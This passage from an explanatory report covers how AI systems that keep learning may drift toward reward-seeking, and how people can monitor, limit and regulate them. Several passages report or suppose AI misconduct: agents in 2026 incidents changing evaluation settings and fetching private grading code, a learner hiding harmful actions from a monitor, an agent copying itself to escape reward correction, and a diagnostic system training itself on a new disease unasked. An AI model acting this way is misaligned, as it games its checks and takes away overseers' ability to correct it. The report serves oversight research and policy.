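The size of the effect varied between tests, and the o3 versions never went through the safety training that a released model receives. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one family of models, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The outcome may depend on how much reinforcement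 learning a model has undergone and on what tasks.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

Following the grader earns reward in almost any environment, so the variety of a model's training may affect whether it becomes a reward-seeker. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes this more likely.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each of 1,000 training updates multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01. At the start, a trick that works in a single environment is 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, which works everywhere. With one environment, both strategies grow equally fast and the trick keeps its lead. With ten environments, each trick benefits from only 100 updates and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about the grader benefits from all 1,000 and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it ends up nearly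 eight times as common as the trick.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* is built more carefully but gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

Both arguments rely on simple models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments like these. Van der Weij's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

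If the hypothesis about variety is right, self-directed learning faces a dilemma. Systems such as SPADE need a constant supply of new environments to keep improving, and variety is also the usual way to correct narrow mistakes about the goal, such as an agent learning to run to the right instead of getting the coin. But the same variety would favour agents that pursue a high score from the grader instead of the intended goal, because that strategy works in every environment with a grader.

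Variety would also help any other strategy that works everywhere, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. Which strategy training reinforces most depends on how often each earns reward, and a grader with loopholes rewards the reward-seeker more often. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore says it is far from certain that models with such motives will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable there, so that the model does not learn to go against their wishes. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly.

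### When training makes a model safer

The mechanism that spreads bad habits can also spread good ones. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. It reported broad improvements on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. OpenAI did not publish its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the result with their own in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026).

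Samyani and Jozdien succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. After 100 training steps, it did better in subject areas that the training had left out and on separate alignment tests. It was also more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful character. The gains were much smaller with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

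The study shows that further learning does not have to make a system less safe, and that a good trait can spread beyond the tasks that taught it. But people chose the traits and designed the reward to favour them. A system that picks its own tasks by difficulty or learning progress would include scenarios that teach these traits only by chance, and would drop them once it stopped improving on them.

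## How can people monitor and limit a system that keeps changing?

A safety test provides evidence about the version tested. An ordinary model stays the same until its developer releases a new version, but a hotel robot that learns every night is slightly different each morning, so last month's results may no longer apply. For example, the refund agent in the misevolution experiments would have passed a test shortly before its safety collapsed.

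*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo unwanted results. To keep these abilities when a system directs its own learning, people can intervene in each of the six decisions.

| Decision | What people can do | Catches | Misses | Costs |
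|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Record what triggered each round of learning | Learning that nobody authorised | Bad lessons with a sensible trigger | Storage, and time to read the records |
| Choosing what to learn | List the permitted subjects and skills | Attempts to learn something else | Bad lessons within a permitted subject | Useful skills that nobody listed |
| Obtaining data | Limit exploration and record every source | Forbidden actions; sources that later prove false | Harms that nobody foresaw | Slower learning; risks to privacy |
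| Defining success | Keep the reward out of the system's reach and correct it | Tampering, and loopholes that people notice | Loopholes with results that look good | Continuing human feedback |
| Updating the system | Require approval and save every version | Harmful updates, before or after release | Damage already done | Delay; lost learning after a rollback |
| Approving the result | Repeat the tests and run a separate monitor | Familiar kinds of harm | Anything outside the tests | Computation; false alarms |

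### Limits and records

A limit is more dependable if it is outside the model. If a developer only writes "do not use the internet" in an agent's instructions, later learning can change how the agent responds to that instruction. Disconnecting the agent's computer from the network blocks access regardless of what the agent has learned.

Physical and software barriers can fail too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses several incidents in 2026, reported by Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute. In each, a leading model broke through its boundaries and acted on real systems without anyone's specific authorisation. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of its own incident, in which agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A self-directed learner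 that could do this could decide for itself what counts as success.

Records help people find out what happened. For the hotel robot, an entry might list what triggered an update (five failed deliveries on the third floor), the training data (camera images of those deliveries), and the version change (212 to 213). The images may show guests, so a complete record is also a privacy risk.

People can check the records against a fingerprint of the system, a short string of characters that a hash function computes from the system's files. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the string. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unlogged model changes, retraining and unexpected shifts in a model's weights as signs that a system may be improving itself. Weights normally change in a system that is supposed to learn, so the warning sign is a change with no matching entry in the records.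 This check would expose an unrequested retraining like the one in Irregular's experiment. The fingerprint also has to cover notes, stored programs and instructions, because an agent can become less safe while its weights stay the same.

A system can learn the wrong lesson even if the record of its learning is complete. The robot wrongly concluded that maps make guests happier, based on real guests and accurate ratings.

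### Safe exploration

Even within its limits, a system that learns by acting has to try things whose results it can't fully predict. Safe exploration means learning this way without causing unacceptable harm. A common formulation adds a cost $c_t$, which measures the harm at each step, to the usual reward $r_t$. The system then looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

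where d is the amount of expected harm that people are willing to accept.

Suppose the hotel robot can carry luggage through the crowded lobby or along a back corridor.

| Route | Reward per delivery | Expected collisions per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 10 | 0.05 |
| Back corridor | 6 | 0.01 |

If the hotel accepts up to 0.02 expected collisions per delivery, the robot does best by taking the lobby for a quarter of its deliveries, which reaches that limit and earns 7 points on average.

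The hotel could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each collision, but it would have to guess the right size. With a penalty of 50 points, the lobby is worth 7.5 and the corridor 5.5, so the robot always takes the lobby and exceeds the limit. With a penalty of 200, the lobby is worth nothing and the robot never goes there.

A limit on expected harm only limits the average, so the robot would still collide with something about 20 times in 1,000 deliveries. A frequent small harm and a rare disaster can also have the same expected harm. A 1% chance of a harm rated 1 and a 0.001% chance of a harm rated 1,000 both count as 0.01, so people may want a separate limit on the probability of a disaster.

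The method handles unknown harms poorly because someone has to include a harm in the cost before the system can avoid it. If the robot learns to save time by leaving suitcases in front of a fire exit, its measured cost is zero because it has had no collisions.

The system also has to estimate the risk of an action it has hardly tried. A robot with a true collision rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of completing 150 deliveries without a collision, so it takes about 150 deliveries without a collision to be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. To show with the same confidence that an action causes a serious accident less than once in a million attempts, the robot would need about 3 million attempts without an accident. Its own experience will rarely be enough, and a novelty detector may fail to flag the action as unfamiliar.

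Practising in a simulator avoids real accidents, but only teaches the robot about harms that the simulator includes. People can also limit the damage from mistakes, including ones nobody foresaw, by making the robot move slowly and preventing it from opening outside doors. They can give a software agent a copy of a database to work on and a small spending allowance. But under these restrictions the robot learns nothing about moving fast, and the agent may learn habits that don't suit the real database.

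### Approving one update after another

Suppose that 1% of a system's updates are harmful and that the tests miss a fifth of those. Each update then has a 0.2% chance of being harmful and passing anyway. If the updates are independent, the probability that at least one harmful update slips through in n updates is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.2)^n$$

The table also shows the result with a second test that misses a fifth of harmful updates independently of the first.

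| Updates | One test | Two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 18% | 4% |
| 500 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 33% |

A system that changed as often as Cursor's coding agent, about every five hours, would reach 500 updates in three and a half months.

The rates in this example are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure. Developers can submit deliberately harmful updates and count how many the tests catch. But those updates will contain only harms the developers thought of, so the true miss rate may be higher.

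Testing less often does not help by itself. If the developer combines the 500 updates into 50 bundles of ten, each bundle has a 9.6% chance of containing a harmful update. With the same miss rate, the chance that at least one harmful bundle passes testing is still 62%. Bundling makes sense if the developer uses the time saved to test each bundle more thoroughly.

Tests also reject harmless updates. If they reject 5% of them, about 25 of the 29 rejections in 500 updates will be false alarms. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to approve rejected updates without checking them carefully.

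How long a missed fault lasts depends on why the tests missed it. Testers who sample a few hundred conversations may miss a rare fault by chance and find it in the next round. But if they never ask about refunds, every round will miss anything wrong that the system has learned about them.

Testers can also miss a slow decline. Suppose no update may lower the refusal rate for harmful requests by more than one percentage point. If testers compare each version only with the one before, the rate can fall from 99% to 69% in 30 updates without breaking this rule. So they also need to compare each version with a fixed starting point.

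Human approval is practical for some systems. If an expert takes four hours to review an update, 500 reviews take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A large company could pay for that, although each update would have to wait for its review. A thousand hotels whose robots learn separately would need a thousand times as much work. They might require human approval only for changes to the weights or to anything involving payments, and let the robots record guests' pillow preferences without it.

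### Going back to an earlier version

If an update turns out harmful, people can restore a saved version. Storage is seldom the main difficulty. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 500 copies would need 70 terabytes.

The larger drawback is lost learning. If a fault entered with update 300 and people discover it after update 340, restoring version 299 also removes the 40 later updates. Developers can't simply add the good ones back, because each round of training started from weights that already contained the fault. Notes are easier to remove one at a time because people can read them.

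A rollback doesn't undo what the system has already done. The hotel won't recover refunds it has paid, and other systems may have copied the robot's notes. The restored robot will also meet the same kinds of guests and receive the same ratings, so it may relearn the bad lesson unless people change the reward or data that taught it.

### A monitor that does not learn with the system

If one model powers both an agent and its checker, a single update can change both. A separate monitor with fixed weights keeps applying the same standard, so it is good at detecting gradual changes that each look minor.

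A fixed monitor becomes outdated as the agent acquires new tools and habits. More of the agent's behaviour will be unlike the behaviour the monitor was built to assess, so the monitor may flag harmless actions and overlook harmful ones. People can update the monitor on a separate schedule from the agent and test each new version on saved examples of bad behaviour.

The learner can also adapt to the monitor. If every alarm lowers the reward, training favours behaviour that sets off no alarm, which the learner can achieve by hiding harmful actions as well as by avoiding them. Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping at least one monitor's alarms out of training, but they then lose a useful source of training data and must still pay for the monitor's computation.

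People also have to decide in advance how they will respond to an alarm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method from military intelligence, in which analysts list the warning signs of a threat beforehand and watch for them. Their scale starts at level 0, where nobody has observed signs of loss of control. At level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments or uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. These levels are too broad for overseeing a single system, so an operator would need more specific rules, such as stopping all learning after one unexplained change to the weights.

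### Auditing the controller

Researchers disagree about how much autonomy a learner should have, partly because they focus on different decisions. Dupoux and colleagues focus on the controller, System M. They expect that giving systems more freedom in how they explore will make it harder to guarantee that they stay aligned with their intended objectives. To reduce this risk, people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it or constrain it.

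System M is a convenient place to monitor and limit the machine, because it handles only summary signals and commands. A log of its decisions would be much smaller than a log of everything the machine saw and did. Because its rules stay fixed, people could study them before release and block certain commands, such as a command to learn from a stranger while the machine is very uncertain.

Such an audit would show when the machine learned and from what, but not what it learned. If the refund agent had had a System M, the log would have shown a high rating followed by a lesson, which looks like normal learning. Another weakness is that the signals come from Systems A and B, which keep changing. If System A becomes overconfident, a fixed rule may switch learning off too early.

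The log would still be useful because auditors could stop a lesson without understanding it, and the log would help them choose which lessons to test. But they would have to rely mostly on the tests to judge those lessons. The proposal also requires a separate controller, which Opus 5 didn't have when it switched between exploring and planning in ARC-AGI-3. Developers would have to build one into future systems to make this kind of audit possible.

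### Correcting the reward from feedback

Silver and Sutton accept that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, and that these agents may be harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. But Silver and Sutton expect learning to make agents safer in some ways. An agent could detect that its behaviour worries people and change it, and human feedback could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. In their example, signs of human concern would change the reward of a paperclip-making agent before it used up the Earth's resources.

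Experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow self-improvement. A new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials. The delay is much shorter for systems that learn from software, where an experiment can take seconds.

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent can exploit feedback like any other reward. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to give good ratings. Silver and Sutton would let feedback determine how much each signal counts, but Byrnes thinks this won't help if every combination of signals rewards something dangerous.

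Byrnes also argues that the correction can come too late. Today, developers watch what an agent does, switch it off if necessary, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and prevent it, for example by copying itself to another computer before developers change the reward.

Silver and Sutton concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They compare the process to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. Byrnes writes in a comment under his essay that he expects the usual cycle of correction to keep working for models like o3, but his argument is about future agents that depend far more on reinforcement learning.

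The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens as agents become more capable. In the experiments with o3, later versions of the model increasingly followed their grader. This is a reason for caution even now, because good feedback scores are weak evidence of how such a model will behave when it isn't graded.

### Whether to forbid full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give AI agents more control. It describes five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, selects tools and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

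"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues against building agents that can write and run code beyond preset limits. At the first four of the paper's five levels of autonomy, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a security breach that its developers did not foresee.

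Mitchell and colleagues cite as a warning an incident in 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the mistake. The example supports human control, but it also shows that such control is effective when people have independent information. Someone who approves an update on the basis of the system's own report lacks that information.

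Supporters of full autonomy reply that highly capable systems could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over even the most general AI. Their proposal faces a more practical difficulty because coding agents now write and run programs all the time, as Opus 5 did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The proposal allows this if the programs stay within preset limits, so its success depends on how well those limits hold. The incidents of 2026 show that they sometimes fail.

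Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, are more concerned with who sets the goals. At the first of their three levels, a system achieves objectives it is given; at the second, it adapts to changes in its environment; at the third, it develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it reaches the third level without responsible human oversight. An autotelic agent that invents its own practice tasks would be at the third level but could still be acceptable under supervision.

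The main argument against human involvement is that it is a bottleneck and progress would be faster without it. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their autonomy. This is a reason to value human involvement, but it does not answer the complaint about speed. A more convincing reply would be that people can set the limits, check the reward and inspect a sample of updates without approving every step. Adewumi and colleagues allow for this, since they want developers and others involved to decide what oversight each application needs. The drawback is that a company in a hurry could describe very light supervision as responsible.

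### Separating prediction from action

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals that would explain and predict the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system's training objective would not depend on the effects of its answers. Because a forecast can influence events, such as an election, the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist.

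Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if developers can build honesty into AI, they can get safety from that honesty.

A Scientist AI could act as a monitor for other systems. When an agent proposes an action a, the monitor estimates the probability of harm, and the surrounding software allows the action only if

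$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \tau$$

where people choose the threshold τ. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and preset criteria then determine whether the installation can go ahead, needs further checks or human approval, or should give way to a safer alternative. A self-directed learner could submit its own updates to the same procedure.

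The threshold has to account for repetition, for the same reason as in the approval of updates. If each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This would answer what used to be the biggest practical objection, that people want agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that the predictor can forecast what agents will do without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. The guarantees cover misalignment that arises within the predictor, and they do not rule out using it as part of an agent. The safety of such an agent would also depend on the goals and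 thresholds in the surrounding software.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the direction of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* promising but thought the paper separates agents too sharply from non-agents. The commenter also expected its safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate, because it should bring the system closer to the single best solution of their training objective.

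Other critics worry that the design will arrive too late, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio answers that the new architecture need not cost more and that developers could build it step by step.

Predicting an update's effects would be hard for any such monitor. In the misevolution experiments, for example, it would have had to predict that a harmless-looking workflow would lead to more malicious code.

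## What do laws and regulators require of systems that keep learning?

Product-safety law usually assumes that a product stays the same. A maker shows that its device is safe, an assessor examines the evidence, and a later change that affects safety requires another assessment. A system that learns daily could therefore need a new assessment every day. The European Union and the United States both try to avoid this by letting makers describe changes in advance, so that the original assessment can cover them.

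### Adaptive systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adaptiveness means a capacity for self-learning that changes the system's behaviour in use, so the same input may lead to a different result. Because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, a system with fixed weights can also be an AI system. Learning alone does not put a system under stricter rules.

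The strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, including many medical devices. A hotel robot that only answers questions would probably fit neither group, but one that identifies guests by their faces might count as a biometric system.

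Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later input. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. For example, if a recruiting system underrates applicants from one region, few of them get hired, and the system gets little data that could correct its mistake. The duty doesn't cover errors a system learns without a feedback loop, such as a false claim it picks up from a web page.

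### Changes planned in advance

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and it needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

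Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the assessment must have covered the change. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that improves at its task or adjusts to new conditions, but not one that takes on a different task.

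Providers decide how much future learning to include in the initial assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A broad description of that learning avoids later reassessments but is harder to test. Under Article 43, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, so no outside body checks that choice beforehand.

It can also be hard to tell a routine update from a substantial modification. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer regularly retrains its recruiting system on the last twelve months of applications. The system is trained on the same kind of data as before, but its relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. Small updates can add up to a large change, so CERRE suggests that regulators consider a periodic reassessment of their combined effect.

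Permitted learning in one system can disrupt another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's maker validated it with the old ratings, so it may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it. Patients then face a new risk, although perhaps neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

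After a system goes on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to follow a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. A recital describes this as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health. They have some freedom to choose the technical means of meeting these requirements, such as logs and repeated tests.

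### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. It kept the wording on adaptiveness, feedback loops and changes determined in advance.

| Rules | Apply from |
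|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 43 and 72 are outside the postponed sections, but the duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, covering quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

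High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not explain how this applies to a system that updates its own weights. If ordinary learning doesn't count as a design change, a maker could sell a system just before the rules apply and let it learn for years without having to meet them. If it does, the exemption could end with the first update.

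Under the Omnibus, outside bodies that apply to assess high-risk AI must specify which types of system they cover, and the list of types includes a separate code for "AI systems that learn from their environment".

### General-purpose models that change after release

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their own rules, which already apply. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat anything the developer does to a model after its main pretraining run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update therefore doesn't normally create a new model in law, but the developer must still meet its duties, including keeping the model's documentation up to date. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

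Another company that modifies a model can itself become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A business whose maintenance agent retrained an open model, as in Irregular's experiment, would normally use far less. But computation is a poor guide to danger. In one of Irregular's demonstrations, a small update removed a refusal from every service that used the model.

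Even a company that significantly modifies a model may take on no new duties if it uses the model only internally. CERRE notes that this exemption does not apply if the internal process is essential for providing a service to others, if the process affects people's rights, or if the model poses systemic risk.

The concept of substantial modification is hard to apply to general-purpose systems because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version against. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CERRE finds this rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour, as when an agent that can plan and use tools begins work in a high-risk area without anyone assigning it that work.

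### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses diseases. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, divides them into three parts:

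- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, such as higher accuracy or compatibility with another type of scanner. It also specifies whether the changes happen automatically, and whether every device gets the same update or devices at different hospitals may diverge.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and deliver it to users.
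- The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

For example, a plan for software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might allow retraining every three months. The maker would test each new version on 2,000 scans kept out of training. It could release a version only if the software found at least 92% of pneumonia cases, raised false alarms for at most 10% of other patients, and met both limits in every age group. If a version failed, the maker would have to keep the old one in use.

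Under the ordinary rules, a change outside the plan requires a new FDA review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The guidance recommends that plans contain a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. A maker therefore can't use a plan to get permission in advance for unspecified changes that its software may later learn.

A device with such a plan does not necessarily learn while in use. Engineers may retrain it in a laboratory and release versions that stay fixed between updates. No reliable public figure shows how many authorised devices keep learning after deployment. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices gives products, makers and authorisation dates, but not which devices update themselves.

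### Voluntary commitments

The US government relies largely on agreements with companies to oversee leading general-purpose models. The main one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, so it does not legally oblige a company to have a model evaluated again after the model changes.

Some leading AI companies have specified in their own safety frameworks when a changed model needs new tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment when a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods), or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase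 in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model.

A company can easily apply such triggers when its engineers start each training run. The triggers are less suited to an agent that changes through its notes and stored skills, because those changes use no training computation. The coding agent that became less safe after saving strategies from its past attempts would not have reached either computation threshold.

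### A diagnostic system that chooses its own disease

Suppose a hospital uses a learning system approved only for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The system flags a group of scans it cannot explain, finds in the hospital's records that the patients were later diagnosed with tuberculosis, and estimates that it could learn to detect the disease quickly. Without being asked, it trains itself on the scans and starts adding "probable tuberculosis" to its reports.

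| What the system does | Under an FDA plan | Under the EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Improves at detecting pneumonia | Allowed, if the plan includes it and the new version passes the tests | Not substantial, if the provider determined the change and had it assessed in advance |
| Trains on tuberculosis scans but reports nothing | Outside the plan; needs review if it could significantly affect the device | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example by making pneumonia detection worse |
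| Reports tuberculosis to doctors | Outside the plan; needs new authorisation | Outside the exception; probably substantial |
| Suggests tuberculosis to its maker as a subject | No change to the device | No change to the system |

In the US, the system fairly clearly could not start diagnosing tuberculosis on its own, because diagnosing another disease goes beyond the device's intended use. In the EU, the older medical device law would be the main obstacle until August 2028. After that, the system could not rely on the exception in Article 43, because nobody had assessed its diagnosis of tuberculosis in advance.

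It is less clear that the modification would be substantial. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends. The Commission's guidelines distinguish this from a system's objectives, which are internal and may arise from its interaction with its environment. Learning to detect tuberculosis was the system's objective, so on a literal reading the provider's purpose had not changed. This argument would be hard to sustain once monitoring revealed the new reports and the provider left them switched on. Regulators could also avoid the problem by adopting CERRE's suggestion to treat a new function with new risks as likely to affect compliance, regardless of intent.

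The Omnibus already uses a test that depends less on intention, though for a very different harm. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market a system that generates intimate images of people without their consent if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of, for example, its training or capabilities. A similar test for self-directed learners would make providers responsible for subjects they could have foreseen their systems learning.

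A harder question is whether a regulator could approve in advance the system's freedom to choose what it learns. If the plan lists tuberculosis, the maker has already chosen the subject. If it allows "any lung disease that the system learns to detect with 95% accuracy", the system can choose, but the change is hardly specific enough for the FDA and may not count as determined in advance under EU law.

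A safe error rate depends on the disease. As with novelty detectors, the same error rates produce far more false alarms for each real case when the disease is rare. A missed case of a contagious disease can also harm people other than the patient. Assessors can't set suitable error limits, or find suitable test scans, for a disease that nobody has named.

The maker could have ten lung diseases assessed in advance, with separate tests for each, and let the system choose which to learn first. This resembles MAGELLAN, which chose what to practise from goals that people had written. The system could also propose other subjects and collect evidence, but the maker would decide whether to apply for approval. Using patients' records for this would still have to comply with data-protection law.

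Before approval, the maker might want to try the new diagnosis on patients. An existing procedure covers the testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, and the Omnibus extends it to products such as medical devices. According to CERRE, the procedure's safeguards include a testing plan, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A system that started such a trial by itself would bypass all three.

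Approval could take months or years, during which the system might recognise tuberculosis in patients whose doctors had missed it. Its maker could prepare by including a general warning in the original assessment. The system could then flag a scan as unlike those it had been approved to interpret, and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.
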